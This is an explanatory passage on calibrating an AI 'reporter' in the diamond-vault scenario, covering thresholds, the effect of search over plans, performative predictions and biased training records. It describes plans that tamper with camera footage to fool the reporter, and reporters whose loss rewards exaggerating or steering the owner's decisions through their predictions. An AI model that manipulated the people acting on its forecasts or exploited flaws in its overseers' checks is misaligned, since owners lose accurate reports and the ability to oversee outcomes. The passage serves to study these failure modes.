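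Ranking is enough for some purposes. Suppose an overconfident reporter doubles every logit, so that 73% becomes 88% and 27% becomes 12%. The order of the plans stays the same, so a search for the highest report chooses the same plan. Similarly, for models that reward a chatbot for good answers, overconfidence seemed to the researcher much less harmful than ranking bad answers above good ones.

But the owner also has to decide whether the best plan needs a guard, and that depends on the probabilities themselves. If the reporter's logits are doubled, it reports a 12.5% chance of theft as 2%. An owner whose guard costs 2% of the diamond's value would then leave the diamond unguarded at every actual risk up to 12.5%. If the owner had enough labelled cases, they could find the right cut-off by measuring how often diamonds disappear at each score. But they would need a new cut-off whenever the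 guard's fee changed, whereas calibrated probabilities would work for any fee.

You also can't tell from error rates alone how risky an accepted plan is. Suppose a threshold lets through 5% of the tampered plans and 98% of the honest ones. If 1% of all plans involve tampering, 0.05% of the accepted plans do. If half of all plans involve tampering, 4.9% of the accepted ones do, which is enough to make the guard worth hiring. A stated probability already includes the base rate from the training data. If only the base rate changes, the probabilities become wrong while the two error rates stay the same, which is an advantage of thresholds. An owner who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities by converting them to odds, multiplying by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old.

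The lack of labels limits both approaches. Measuring false alarms requires only honest plans, which people can often supply. Measuring how much tampering goes undetected requires examples of tampering, and testers can produce only the kinds they know how to make. Using the two bell curves requires no examples, but we must assume that the lower one contains the fakes. Under that assumption, the heights of the two curves at each score also give a probability for that score, so a threshold is no easier to justify than a probability.

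The same researcher suggested that an uncalibrated method could still help with forecasts if people asked questions such as whether the probability of an event is between 0.4 and 0.5. Honest answers for a full set of intervals would contain the same information as a probability. But to train on such questions, people would have to work out the right interval from how often the event happened in many similar cases, which is also how they would check calibration.

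### What a search does to calibrated reports

Suppose the SmartVault's search considers 500 plans, and the reporter gives each of them a 99% chance of being safe. If that figure is correct on average, about five of the plans are unsafe. If the plans' outcomes are also independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

How much this matters depends on how the search chooses among the 500.

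| How the search chooses a plan | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| Each unsafe plan is ten times as likely to be chosen as each safe one | about 9% |
| At random from the 50 plans with the best footage | at most 10% |
| By the best footage, which always belongs to an unsafe plan if there is one | 99.3% |

The last row is an extreme case, but tampering can produce whatever footage the evaluators like best, while a defence without tampering may leave the room in a mess. In all four rows, the reports are perfectly calibrated over the 500 plans.

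The third row can be calculated from the number of unsafe plans, which is five on average. Even if all of them are among the best 50, a random choice from those 50 has a 10% chance of being unsafe. In general, choosing at random from the best-looking fraction f of plans multiplies the average risk by at most 1/f. The owner gives up some quality in exchange for this limit.

The reports would stay calibrated after the search if they were calibrated within every group of plans that the search treats differently. For example, choosing plans by their footage would do no harm if the reports were calibrated both for plans with excellent footage and for plans with mediocre footage. For the same reason, choosing the plan with the highest report is harmless when the reports are exactly calibrated and the plans are independent draws from the population on which the reports are calibrated. Among plans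 reported as 99.9% likely to be safe, one in a thousand is unsafe, and choosing a plan because of its report doesn't make it less safe.

Exact calibration is too much to expect, though, and a search can find errors that are too rare to noticeably affect the average loss. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reporter. The reporter gives each of these plans a 99.99% probability of keeping the diamond, higher than it gives any ordinary plan, but they always lose it. On randomly chosen plans, this flaw adds about 0.0001 to the Brier loss, and a test on 1,000 labelled plans would have about a 90% chance of including none that exploit it. A search through 100,000 plans for the highest reported probability would find about ten of them and almost certainly choose one.

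More accurate reports help, but verifying higher accuracy takes more labelled plans. To keep the chance of even one unsafe plan among 500 at 1%, the risk per plan would have to be about 0.002%. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the owner would need about 150,000 labelled plans of the same kinds as the 500, without a single loss.

The experiments described above all use fixed sets of cases, so they don't measure the effect of a search. Roger and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and propose training a system that gains from tampering, to see whether the detectors still catch it. Canavan and colleagues add that people who use a method to detect wrongdoing they couldn't notice themselves may not learn that the method is inadequate until something goes badly wrong.

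### When reports change what happens

We have assumed so far that reports don't affect the events they describe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this, and that McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. The assumption fails when the diamond's owner responds to a report by hiring guards, because the guards change the chance of theft.

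Suppose a diamond has a 10% chance of being stolen without a guard and no chance with one, and the owner hires a guard whenever the reported chance is above 2%. If the reporter states 10%, the owner hires the guard, no theft occurs, and the Brier loss is 0.01. If it states 2.1%, the owner also hires the guard, and the loss is 0.0004. If it states 1%, the diamond is left unguarded, and the expected loss is 0.098. The reporter therefore minimizes its loss by stating a number just above 2%. No report would be accurate, because any number above 2% prevents the theft and any other number leaves the chance at 10%.

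Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied such situations in general. They call a report a fixed point if it is still accurate once the reporter has made it. When the chance of an event varies continuously with the report, at least one fixed point exists, but the report with the lowest expected loss usually isn't a fixed point. Suppose 70% is a fixed point, and each percentage point added to the report raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The report with the lowest expected Brier loss is then 76.7%, although it raises the true chance to only 71.3%. The exaggeration makes the outcome slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

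Even among accurate reports, the loss can favour some over others. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers act on the prediction. Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss favours 10% and 90% over 60%, and a report of 90% would make a run very likely.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the report's influence, some proper losses bring the best report as close to accuracy as one likes, but these losses must penalise errors at some probabilities exponentially more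 than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper loss can guarantee this accuracy.

A simpler remedy is to hold the chances of the outcomes fixed while training adjusts the report. The best report is then the accurate one, and repeating the process leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions. Training on a fixed set of labelled cases works this way. The labels already exist, so the reporter's answers can't change them, and training gives it no incentive to steer its owner. The reporter may still become inaccurate once the owner starts to act on its answers. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes would bring back the incentive to steer the owner.

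A fixed dataset is more exposed to a different problem: only executed plans have outcomes. Work on decision scoring rules examines this problem for experts who advise on a choice. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of keeping the diamond safe and another has 5%. The owner executes the plan with the higher stated chance, and the expert is scored only on that plan. Honest reports lead the owner to the first plan, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the expert states 0% for the first plan and 5% for the second, the owner executes the second, and the expected loss is 0.0475. The false statement about the first plan adds no loss because that plan is never executed. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that proper rules can reward false predictions in such settings.

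Chen and colleagues later proposed that the decision maker choose partly at random. Suppose the diamond's owner gives every plan some chance of being executed, then divides the executed plan's loss by the chance it had. The expert's expected loss is the sum of the losses for all plans, so the expert can't lower it by influencing which plan is chosen. But this requires the owner to sometimes execute a plan that will almost certainly lose the diamond.

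A reporter trained on past records has no influence over which plans the owner executed, but the records contain outcomes only for those plans. If the owner chose plans using only information that the reporter can read, its probabilities can still be correct for the kinds of plans that were executed, but the loss has no effect on its answers for the kinds that the owner always rejected. If the owner also used other information, the recorded frequencies are biased. Suppose 100 plans look identical to the reporter, and 20 of them would end in theft. An inspector on the spot notices 10 of those 20 and cancels them. Theft then occurs in 10 of the remaining 90 plans, so the reporter learns to state 11%. The real risk for similar plans that no inspector has seen is 20%, almost twice as high.

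Executing a few randomly chosen plans without inspection would correct this figure. It would also provide labels for some kinds of plans that the owner used to reject. But a theft hidden by a hacked camera would still be recorded as a safe diamond.
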